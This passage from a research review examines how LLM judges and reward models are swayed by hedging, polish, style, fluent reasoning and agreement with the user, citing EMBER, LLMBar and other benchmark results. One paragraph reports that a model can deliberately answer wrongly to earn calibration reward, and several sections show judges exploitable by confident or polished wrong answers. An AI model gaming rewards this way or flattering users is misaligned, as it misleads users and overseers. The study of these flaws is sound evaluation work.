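In chat, the correct answer is less clearly the better one. A Hard comparison may pair a correct 40-token answer with a 400-token answer that contains a factual error but also a good deal of accurate information. The short answer is better if the error concerns what the user asked about, as with Schrödinger's cat, but some readers would reasonably prefer the long one if the error is a wrong date in the sixth paragraph. GPT-6 Astra's errors on Hard chat questions could include some of these cases, but finding out would require people to read the pairs and judge how much each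 error matters.

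## Does a confident wrong answer beat a hedged right one?

For some evaluators it does. Small LLM judges from 2024 chose a confident wrong answer about half the time over a right one hedged with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". Several reward models from 2025 do much the same when the wrong answer is simply direct. Newer LLM judges mostly choose the right answer, at least on factual questions.

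### How EMBER works

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a benchmark that presents each answer in plain, confident and hedged versions. Its question-answering part has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions and that people had marked right or wrong. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and one of these answers, and decides whether that answer is correct.

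The other part has 823 pairs, each with a right and a wrong GPT-4o response to the same instruction. Each response has three versions, so each pair has nine combinations. In one conflict pair, the right answer is "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53", and the wrong one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Judges saw each pair in both orders.

EMBER uses the 20 confident phrases and 20 hedges that language models produced most often in an earlier count, each in proportion to its frequency. GPT-4o worked them into the answers, and the researchers corrected the few that sounded unnatural. About a fifth of the hedges used are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know", which a strict reader could take as withdrawing the answer rather than only doubting it.

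### What the judges of 2024 did

The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
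| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Even when given the reference answer, Llama-3-8B accepted a smaller share of hedged right answers than of unhedged wrong ones. Hedging lowered the larger Llama-3 model's accuracy on right answers by only three points. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, though, since GPT-4o lost 19 points and GPT-4 Turbo gained two. Hedging also led four of the five judges to reject more wrong answers, which raised their accuracy on those.

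The figures for the pairs are the percentages of verdicts that favored the right answer. The last column is the hedge's cue weight, calculated from the first two columns of figures.

| Judge | Both plain | Hedged right, plain wrong | Hedged right, confident wrong | Confident right, hedged wrong | Weight of hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 89.4 | 1.34 |
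| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 93.5 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 88.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 93.1 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 0.61 |

Every judge was slightly more accurate when the wrong answer was confident than when it was plain. The judges seem to have penalized phrases like "I am certain" too, though less than hedges. The wrong answer therefore benefited from the hedge in the right answer rather than from its own confidence.

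GPT-4o lost 19 points when grading GPT-4's answers singly but only three to five when comparing pairs here. One likely reason is that a judge grading one answer must decide whether "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…" counts as an answer, while a judge comparing two only has to pick the better one.

The bias against hedging can change which chatbot wins a comparison. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. The same judge lost only three points in the single-answer test. In the chatbot comparison, both answers could be right or both wrong, so the judge often had to choose on something other than correctness, such as hedging.

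### Human readers with and without an answer key

The phrasing hardly affected EMBER's human judges. Nine people graded the same 100 answers, three for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had the reference answer and were told to check whether each answer matched it. The result shows that people can match a hedged answer to a reference answer, which most people reading a chatbot's answer don't have.

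Tone matters more when there is no answer key to check against. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's explanation of a moral judgment about an illustrated scenario. Many of the explanations contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, apparently because readers checked less. It hardly changed how far they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

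*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the source of EMBER's list of phrases, concluded that the human raters who supply preference labels are biased against uncertain language, and that training on their choices makes models less likely to express doubt. Reward models learn from the same kind of choices.

### The reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including school mathematics and the broad knowledge test MMLU. They put an expression of uncertainty in front of an answer and left the answer itself alone. Averaged over the four datasets, the results in percent were:

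| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Right beats wrong, both direct | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Weight of hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 33.6 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3 | 58.7 | 28.1 | 1.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 76.2 | 53.1 | 1.04 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 74.7 | 52.1 | 1.00 |
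| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 72.8 | 45.7 | 1.16 |

Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major leaderboard at the time, chose the hedged right answer over a direct wrong one less than half the time. Hedging affects the four newer models about as much as it affected the Llama-3 judges of 2024.

The five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the Allen Institute's model, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers.

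In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues used confidence labels instead of hedges. They first recorded whether each reward model scored the right answer highest among the choices. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which version scored best. A well-calibrated model should favour "high" when it can recognise the right answer and a lower label when it can't. The rank correlation between the preferred label and success in scoring the right answer highest was 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Qwen-based models, and zero for DeBERTa.

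The model with the highest correlation also had the second-largest penalty for hedges. This is possible because a constant preference does not affect a correlation. A reward model that favoured "high" on questions it could answer and "medium" on all the others would have a correlation of 1, even though it never preferred "low".

### Newer LLM judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of recent judges. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and had a language model make the wrong answer sound assertive and the right one tentative. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Google's Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

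They report no accuracy for plain pairs, but since it can't exceed 100%, the new wording lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by at most one point and that of the other two by at most seven to eight. A warning not to penalise doubt or reward certainty raised Gemma's accuracy to 96.4% and gpt-oss's to 96.0%, which suggests that tone had caused about half of their errors. Claude's accuracy stayed at 99.0%. In EMBER, a similar warning and a request for step-by-step reasoning also helped the older judges, but only partly.

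It is unclear how many of the right answers were actually hedged. The example Yin and colleagues print, "Nothing in particular happens to you [sic] hair and fingernails after you die", contains no hedge. They checked 50 pairs by hand for natural wording and unchanged facts. If many right answers were plain, the test mostly compared plain answers with confident ones, and EMBER's judges did well on such pairs in 2024.

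A companion test on the same benchmark, in which the wrong answer cites invented research, was much harder. Claude got 78.8% right and Gemma got 51.0%. One of the test's correct answers ends "not totally sure though", so hedging may have contributed to some of those errors too.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers more judges but has the same weakness. It removes assertive wording from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, but in its printed example the better answer is plain, not hedged. The rewording overturned 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 11.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Models fine-tuned as judges were the most vulnerable, with 26 to 68% of their correct verdicts overturned.

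The two 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 models lost only 6 to 7% of their correct verdicts here. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, a hedge overturned at least 30% of the same two models' correct verdicts. The difference makes sense if admitted doubt lowers these models' scores and added confidence barely changes them. Answer length may matter too, because a hedge makes up much more of a one-line answer than of a chatbot's full reply.

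It is less clear that reasoning before the verdict helps. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* credits reasoning for how few verdicts Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini lost. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length first, lost only 9.0% of its verdicts, a smaller share than two of those three models. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by running small Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the 4B model kept its verdict more often under every bias they tested, by about six points on average, but they did not test hedging.

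The judges in these tests prefer confident wrong answers to hedged right ones less often than the small judges of 2024 did, and the strongest hardly ever does. It is less clear whether judges now penalize hedging itself less. GPT-4o got 90.3% of such pairs right in 2024, though on different questions, so the scores of Gemma and gpt-oss don't show a clear improvement. A judge can also penalize hedging heavily and still be highly accurate.

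There is some evidence that assertive wording still influences models that answer questions. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) put a note with a false answer into one model's prompt. An assertive note caused 16 percentage points more errors than a hedged one, and 27 points more when the note also gave a reason.

### When is it fair to mark a hedge down?

People tend to hedge when they are less likely to be right, so a judge that can't check an answer might reasonably treat the hedge as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the fair adjustment:

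$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a chatbot hedges 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If an answer is hedged, a judge that would otherwise give it an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, should divide those odds by 3, which lowers the chance to 57%. In a cue-conflict test the experimenter adds the hedges, so they carry no information about whether the answer is right, but the judge has no way to detect this.

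This is a good objection to tests in which the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, but not to EMBER's question-answering part, where the judges had the reference answer. The only defence of those judges is that a hedge like "I don't know" may withdraw the answer, and a clear rule can settle whether it does. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grading prompt under which a response counts as correct if it presents the reference answer as the most likely, however hedged. Responses that refuse to choose get a separate grade.

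It is doubtful that a chatbot's hedges carry much information. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that current models' uncertainty phrases are a poor guide to their internal confidence, though the models rank the phrases somewhat consistently across tasks. The fair adjustment for a hedge is therefore probably smaller for a chatbot than for a careful human writer.

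*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses human raters to test whether a judge's response to a cue is fair or biased. If competent people also mark an answer down for the cue, the judge may be using real information. For four cues other than hedging, the human ratings stayed within 0.3 points while the judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56. Applying this check to hedging would require raters who have to assess the answers without an answer key.

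Fein and colleagues instead propose a ranking that an evaluator's scores $r$ should follow:

$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

An evaluator can reasonably penalise a hedged right answer, since the hedge makes it less useful. The penalty becomes a bias when it puts a right answer below a wrong one, or when the evaluator also applies it to wrong answers, which hedging improves. Comparing a direct wrong answer with a hedged one is especially useful because both make the same false claim, so an evaluator that detects the error should not score the direct version higher.

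A fixed penalty for hedging can't produce this ranking. If every hedge costs $h$ points, the first inequality requires $h \ge 0$ and the last requires $h \le 0$, so $h$ must be zero. The evaluator has to judge the claim before the tone if a hedge is to lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

The ranking therefore applies only to evaluators that can do the task, as Fein and colleagues say. It also applies only to questions that have a definite answer. If someone asks in March whether it will rain on a given day in July, "probably not" is a better reply than "no", even if the day turns out dry.

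An evaluator that is unsure of the answer should sometimes prefer the hedged version of a right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by splitting the questions according to whether the reward model had ranked the direct answers correctly. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had ranked them correctly, it preferred the direct right answer to its hedged version in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it had ranked them incorrectly, and so had reason to doubt the right answer, it still preferred the direct version in 87 to 100%. This looks like a nearly fixed penalty for hedging. The Allen Institute's model did better on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version in 85% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly and 24% when it hadn't.

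### What the bias would teach a model about doubt

A policy model trained against a fixed penalty for hedging scores higher when it drops the hedge, whether its answer is right or wrong and however sure it is, so training teaches it never to admit doubt.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that teaches the opposite. The model states a probability $p$ that its answer is right, and its reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate stated probabilities are. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one,

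$$R = c - (p-c)^2$$

If we treat a direct answer as a claim of 100% and a hedged one as a claim of 60%, the rewards are 1 for direct and right, 0.84 for hedged and right, −0.36 for hedged and wrong, and −1 for direct and wrong. Fein and colleagues propose the same order. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.36 if it hedges and 0.20 if it answers directly. The direct answer is better only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

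In the experiments, ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made stated confidence less accurate, while this reward made it more accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared a range of rewards and found that those favouring overconfidence tended to produce overconfident models, and those favouring underconfidence tended to produce underconfident ones. It also describes how, when calibration is rewarded too heavily, a model can answer wrongly on purpose and earn credit for its low confidence. The middle step of the ranking is meant to prevent this by keeping every right answer at least level with every wrong one.

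Benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong create a similar incentive, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

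Removing a reward model's penalty for hedges would stop it from discouraging doubt, but wouldn't teach the policy model when to express it. Hedging would no longer affect the score, whether the answer was right or wrong, so a chatbot that added "I'm not sure" to every reply would score as well as one that added it only where it was likely to be wrong.

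## Can a polished answer to the wrong task win?

The strongest LLM judges of 2026 seldom prefer a polished answer that does something other than what the user asked. Several judges from 2023 preferred such an answer most of the time, and small judges still often do. Polish in these tests combines several cues, since the wrong answer may be longer, more fluent and better organised all at once.

### How LLMBar makes its misleading answers

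*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. A hundred "natural" pairs come from older preference datasets, where people's choices were often a matter of taste. In one example, the instruction was to write any yes-or-no question, and a question about lunch was marked as better than one about a meeting. The researchers removed such pairs or edited them so that one answer was objectively better.

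The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", and 134 of these use a stronger writer's answer to a similar instruction. Take the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4". A program searches the same dataset $\mathcal{D}$ for the most similar instruction that still asks for something else:

$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

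Here $I$ is the original instruction, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two instructions are in meaning, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps out instructions that mean the same thing. For the cube, the search found "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" A weak model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answered the original instruction. The wrong answer in the pair is the dataset's own answer to the similar one, which came from a stronger model or a person. LLaMA's answer was 144, and the researchers corrected it to 96. The judge therefore has to choose between the bare number 96 and a paragraph that ends with the formula $6s^2$ and never gives the area. (The paragraph also tells the reader to multiply the side "by itself twice", which is muddled, so the wrong task isn't its only fault.)

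For 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer is a good explanation of the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry". These pairs are less varied because GPT-4 usually just swapped one phrase for a related one.

In another 47 pairs, GPT-4 deliberately wrote a wrong answer that was plausible but useless. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously silly, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 in which the number 4 plays hide and seek. One successful attempt answered a request for a nickname with "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'". The better answer asks the user for an interesting fact to base a nickname on.

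The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer says there was an independence referendum. The wrong answer describes the region's location, culture and politics at length but never mentions the vote.

To keep only hard cases, Zeng and colleagues showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right. This filter makes the set especially hard for ChatGPT. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

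Two of the researchers who had not written the pairs labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 75 (94%). If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was right about 97% of the time. People agreed much more often on LLMBar than on MT-Bench, where agreement was 63%, so a low score on LLMBar is hard to attribute to differences in taste.

### The judges of 2023

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the mean of the four adversarial groups, whatever their size.

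| Evaluator | Natural | Similar instruction, from dataset | Similar instruction, by GPT-4 | Useless answer, by GPT-4 | By hand | Adversarial mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 with rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
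| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| Reward model, AI labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

GPT-4's drop from 93.5% on LLMBar's natural pairs to 73.1% on its adversarial pairs doesn't measure how much weight GPT-4 gives to polish, because the natural pairs are different questions, not neutral versions of the adversarial ones. LLMBar also has no aligned pairs, in which the correct answer is also the more polished one, so it can't be used to detect a judge that simply prefers plain answers.

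Scores far below 50% are easier to interpret. LLaMA-2-70B chose the stronger writer's answer to the wrong instruction about four times in five. The filter explains some of ChatGPT's low score, but LLaMA-2 was not used in the filtering. On the useless answers, which do respond to the right instruction, LLaMA-2 scored close to chance.

In an extra test, the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer. GPT-4 chose the compliant answer 97.5% of the time, while LLaMA-2 chose it only 5.9% of the time. LLaMA-2 apparently chose whichever answer would be good in general, regardless of the instruction.

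The "rules" in the table are a few extra lines in the prompt. They tell the judge to consider first whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. An answer should also contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. With these rules, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 14.5 points on the similar instructions from the dataset but by only 1.1 on the useless answers. That makes sense, because the rules have the judge check whether an answer does the right task, and "Nickname" appears to do it.

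Weaker judges gained less. The rules raised LLaMA-2's adversarial mean to 37.1% and lowered ChatGPT's slightly, to 30.6%.

Asking GPT-4 to write a brief explanation before its verdict, with the same rules, lowered its accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that these explanations often favoured the better-looking answer even more strongly. GPT-4 did better, at 82.6%, when it answered the instruction itself and used that answer as a reference. Adding a few of its own questions about what a good answer must contain gave the best result, 82.8%.

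Jayarao and colleagues later wrote a rubric specifically for the similar-instruction pairs. In it, they told the judge to check that the answer exactly matches the stated task and to penalise an answer that solves a similar task instead. A developer who knows the likely fault can use such a rubric, but a high score with it wouldn't show that the judge can find faults the rubric doesn't describe.

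### Current scores on LLMBar

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on all 419 pairs. The prompt put correctness first and following instructions second, and told the judges not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.2% | not tested |
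| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.3% | 84.7% (one order only) |

These figures combine natural and adversarial pairs. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 judged every natural pair correctly, it must have been right on at least 88.7% of the adversarial pairs, well above the accuracy of the 2023 version of GPT-4.

Progress looks slower for judges that don't reason first. Counting all 419 pairs equally, the old GPT-4 scored about 84.5% when given the rules, and about 87% when also given its own answer and questions. GPT-5.6 without reasoning is only slightly better than that, though the prompts differ.

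Small judges are still weak on the adversarial pairs. *VERA* (2026) describes a training method that brings judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters to 65.0% and 70.2%, compared with 59.6% and 57.1% for the best rival methods.

Subramanian also found a way to improve some typed decision models. Clef, a model from Cloudflare, scored 64.0% when it chose between the two answers and 81.1% when it rated each answer separately on a checklist of yes-or-no questions, one of which asks whether the answer follows every explicit instruction. The gain may come from naming the fault to look for, as the 2023 rules did, from judging each answer without seeing the better-looking rival, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The strongest decision models, which scored about 88%, did not improve with the checklist method.

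### Research ideas in fifteen versions

LLMBar changes the task and the polish together. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied style and substance separately in proposals for scientific research, where a judge may have to pick a few ideas to pursue out of hundreds. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 produce versions of each:

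- three controls: the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric
- five changes of style: wordier, grander, more confident, with more stress on novelty, or with more stress on applications
- three changes of substance: a "hollow" version without the supporting content, a "flawed" version with a weakness in its logic, and an "enriched" version with more content
- four combinations, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence

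Judges rated every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so once with no background, once with a fixed set of papers from the field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

Ji and colleagues summarise the ratings in three scores. The *Style Bias Index* measures how far a change of style moves the rating. With $J$ for the judge's rating, it is the average over ideas and rating criteria of

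$$\big|\,(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\,\big| = \big|\,J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{paraphrase}}\,\big|$$

The rating of the plain version cancels out, so the index compares the rating of the styled version with that of a paraphrase. Because only the size of the difference counts, random variation in a judge's ratings also raises the index.

The *Substance Recognition Rate* is the share of pairs in which the idea with more substance gets the higher rating. An enriched idea should rate above a plain one, and a plain one above a hollow or flawed one. The *Adversarial Win Rate* is the same share for conflict pairs, in which a strong idea in plain language is matched against a weak one in persuasive language. Both rates count a tie as a failure.

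These are the averages for four general-purpose judges over the three settings:

| Method | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider style first | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes on style from a strong LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes on style from a trained model | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

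The averages hide large differences between models. With no background, Qwen3.5-4B rated the strong plain idea above the weak persuasive one in 94% of conflict pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in only 63%.

These results are weak evidence that style outweighs substance, despite the study's title. Direct judges did slightly better on the conflict pairs than on the pairs that test substance alone, though the comparison is rough because the two sets aren't matched. The main problem seems to be that the judges often failed to rate the stronger idea higher, even without a style conflict.

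Part of the style effect may also be legitimate. Clarity ratings shifted the most (1.185), and a wordier or grander version may in fact be less clear. Feasibility came next at 0.702. If the five criteria count equally, the average shift for novelty, significance and rigour is only about 0.3. Human checkers found that about 93% of the sampled style rewrites kept the scientific substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped ones did.

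A low Style Bias Index isn't enough either. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of 0.078 on papers from the field but scored zero on the other two measures. It evidently gave nearly every version the same rating.

The proposed remedy leaves the judge unchanged and adds a small model that writes it a note. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and includes a warning about what not to reward. Ji and colleagues trained the small model to write notes that would lead the judge to the same ratings as ideal notes. The notes mostly improved the judge's recognition of substance, while the style index fell by only about a tenth. A description of style shouldn't by itself help a judge find a logical flaw, so the notes may also convey something about substance or break ties between ratings.

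Notes from a strong general-purpose LLM overcorrected. Judges won 85% of the conflict pairs with them, but the style index nearly doubled.

### When the judge sees the reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before answering can also be polished but lead to a wrong answer. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, reasoned consistently from that mistake, and gave the wrong name.

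Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess such answers with and without the reasoning. The judge had to say whether it was certain that the answer was correct. From their results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, one can calculate the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answer alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer alone | With its reasoning |
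| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 92 | 34 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the small judges but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 find mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all five judges. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when the answer was wrong.

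A test set with mostly correct answers can hide the problem. Qwen3-8B correctly answers 94% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When Qwen3-14B judged these answers, showing it the reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.6% to 94.0%, because it then accepted almost all of them. On harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing it the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 56.4%.

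To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues disrupted the reasoning's fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit around the Sun. They then varied factuality by making some of these sentences false. The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge accepted when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning. About 45% of the answers were correct.

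| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant true sentences | Irrelevant false sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Breaking the flow of the reasoning had a much larger effect than adding falsehoods, and it didn't make the judges better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. The same sentences had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o accepted 39.2% of the answers.

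The inserted facts had nothing to do with the question, so the experiment shows how judges react to signs of confusion, not whether they can find the faulty step. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. If they had worked out their own answers, they might have been less easily misled by a fluent but mistaken chain of thought.

### Why polish has an advantage

A judge can detect fluency, structure and detail from the text alone. But to find the fault in any of these three tests, it has to do at least part of the task, by working out what the user wanted, thinking through the proposed research or recalling the relevant fact. Otherwise, as with length, it has to judge mostly by polish.

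Zeng and colleagues tested this with two-digit additions in base 9, a number system without the digit 9. Even with the rules, GPT-4 chose the correct sum only 21.3% of the time, and writing a brief explanation before the verdict raised this to 22.2%. When GPT-4 first wrote its own answer and a few questions to check, it scored 93.5%.

Giving the judge a reference answer has a similar effect. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question and asked decision models whether each response agreed with it. The accuracy of pplx-flash, a small Perplexity model, rose from 70.0% to 91.4%. On RM-Bench, the small open model Kev-4B normally lost 26 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but it lost none when given a reference answer.

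Li and colleagues found the same divide without changing the prompt. JEV, which gives its verdict without reasoning, scored within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety and checking claims against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the verdict.

A reference answer only helps if the question has one right answer. Some questions set precise requirements for the form of the answer, which many different texts can satisfy. On these, Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28% of the time with a reference answer, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and 50% of the time with a checklist. A research proposal has no answer key either, so its judge has to assess the substance unaided.

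## Do agreement, jargon, vagueness or keywords sway the verdict?

Agreement with the user and vagueness clearly sway some evaluators. LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 chose flattering and vague answers more often than people did. When the user suggests a wrong answer, one recent reward model picks a wrong answer on more than half of the questions it would otherwise get right, and three others do so on 24 to 43%. Jargon and keywords have less effect. Reward models show no overall preference for jargon, whereas people dislike it. LLM graders seldom give a wrong answer much credit for using the right keywords, but they sometimes mark down a right answer that avoids them.

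### Five cues and a human vote

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the widest comparison of such cues with human preferences, testing length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (often called *sycophancy*) and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena. For agreement, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion the answer could agree with, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they chose scientific questions because a vague answer to one is plainly worse. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people.

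Both answers in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites, one with more of the cue and one with less. In the jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise keeping blood pressure and weight healthy becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". For every cue except vagueness, three crowd workers from the US or UK compared the answers in each pair. They could vote for a tie and had to explain their choice.

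The evaluators were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the preference data that Skywork published in 2024, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

None of the answers contains a planted error, so the pairs show whether an evaluator favors answers with a cue, but not whether it would accept a wrong answer because of that cue.

### What evaluators liked and what people liked

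On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. To interpret that figure, it helps to know how often they would disagree if their choices had nothing to do with people's. If an evaluator chooses the version with the cue in a share $s$ of the pairs and people choose it in a share $h$, unrelated choices would differ in a share

$$s(1-h) + (1-s)h$$

The last column of the table gives this figure for the reward models.

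| Cue | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Disagreement | If unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 45% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Agreement | slightly less than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | less often | over 50% | |

(The limit for length follows from the average and the other four figures.)

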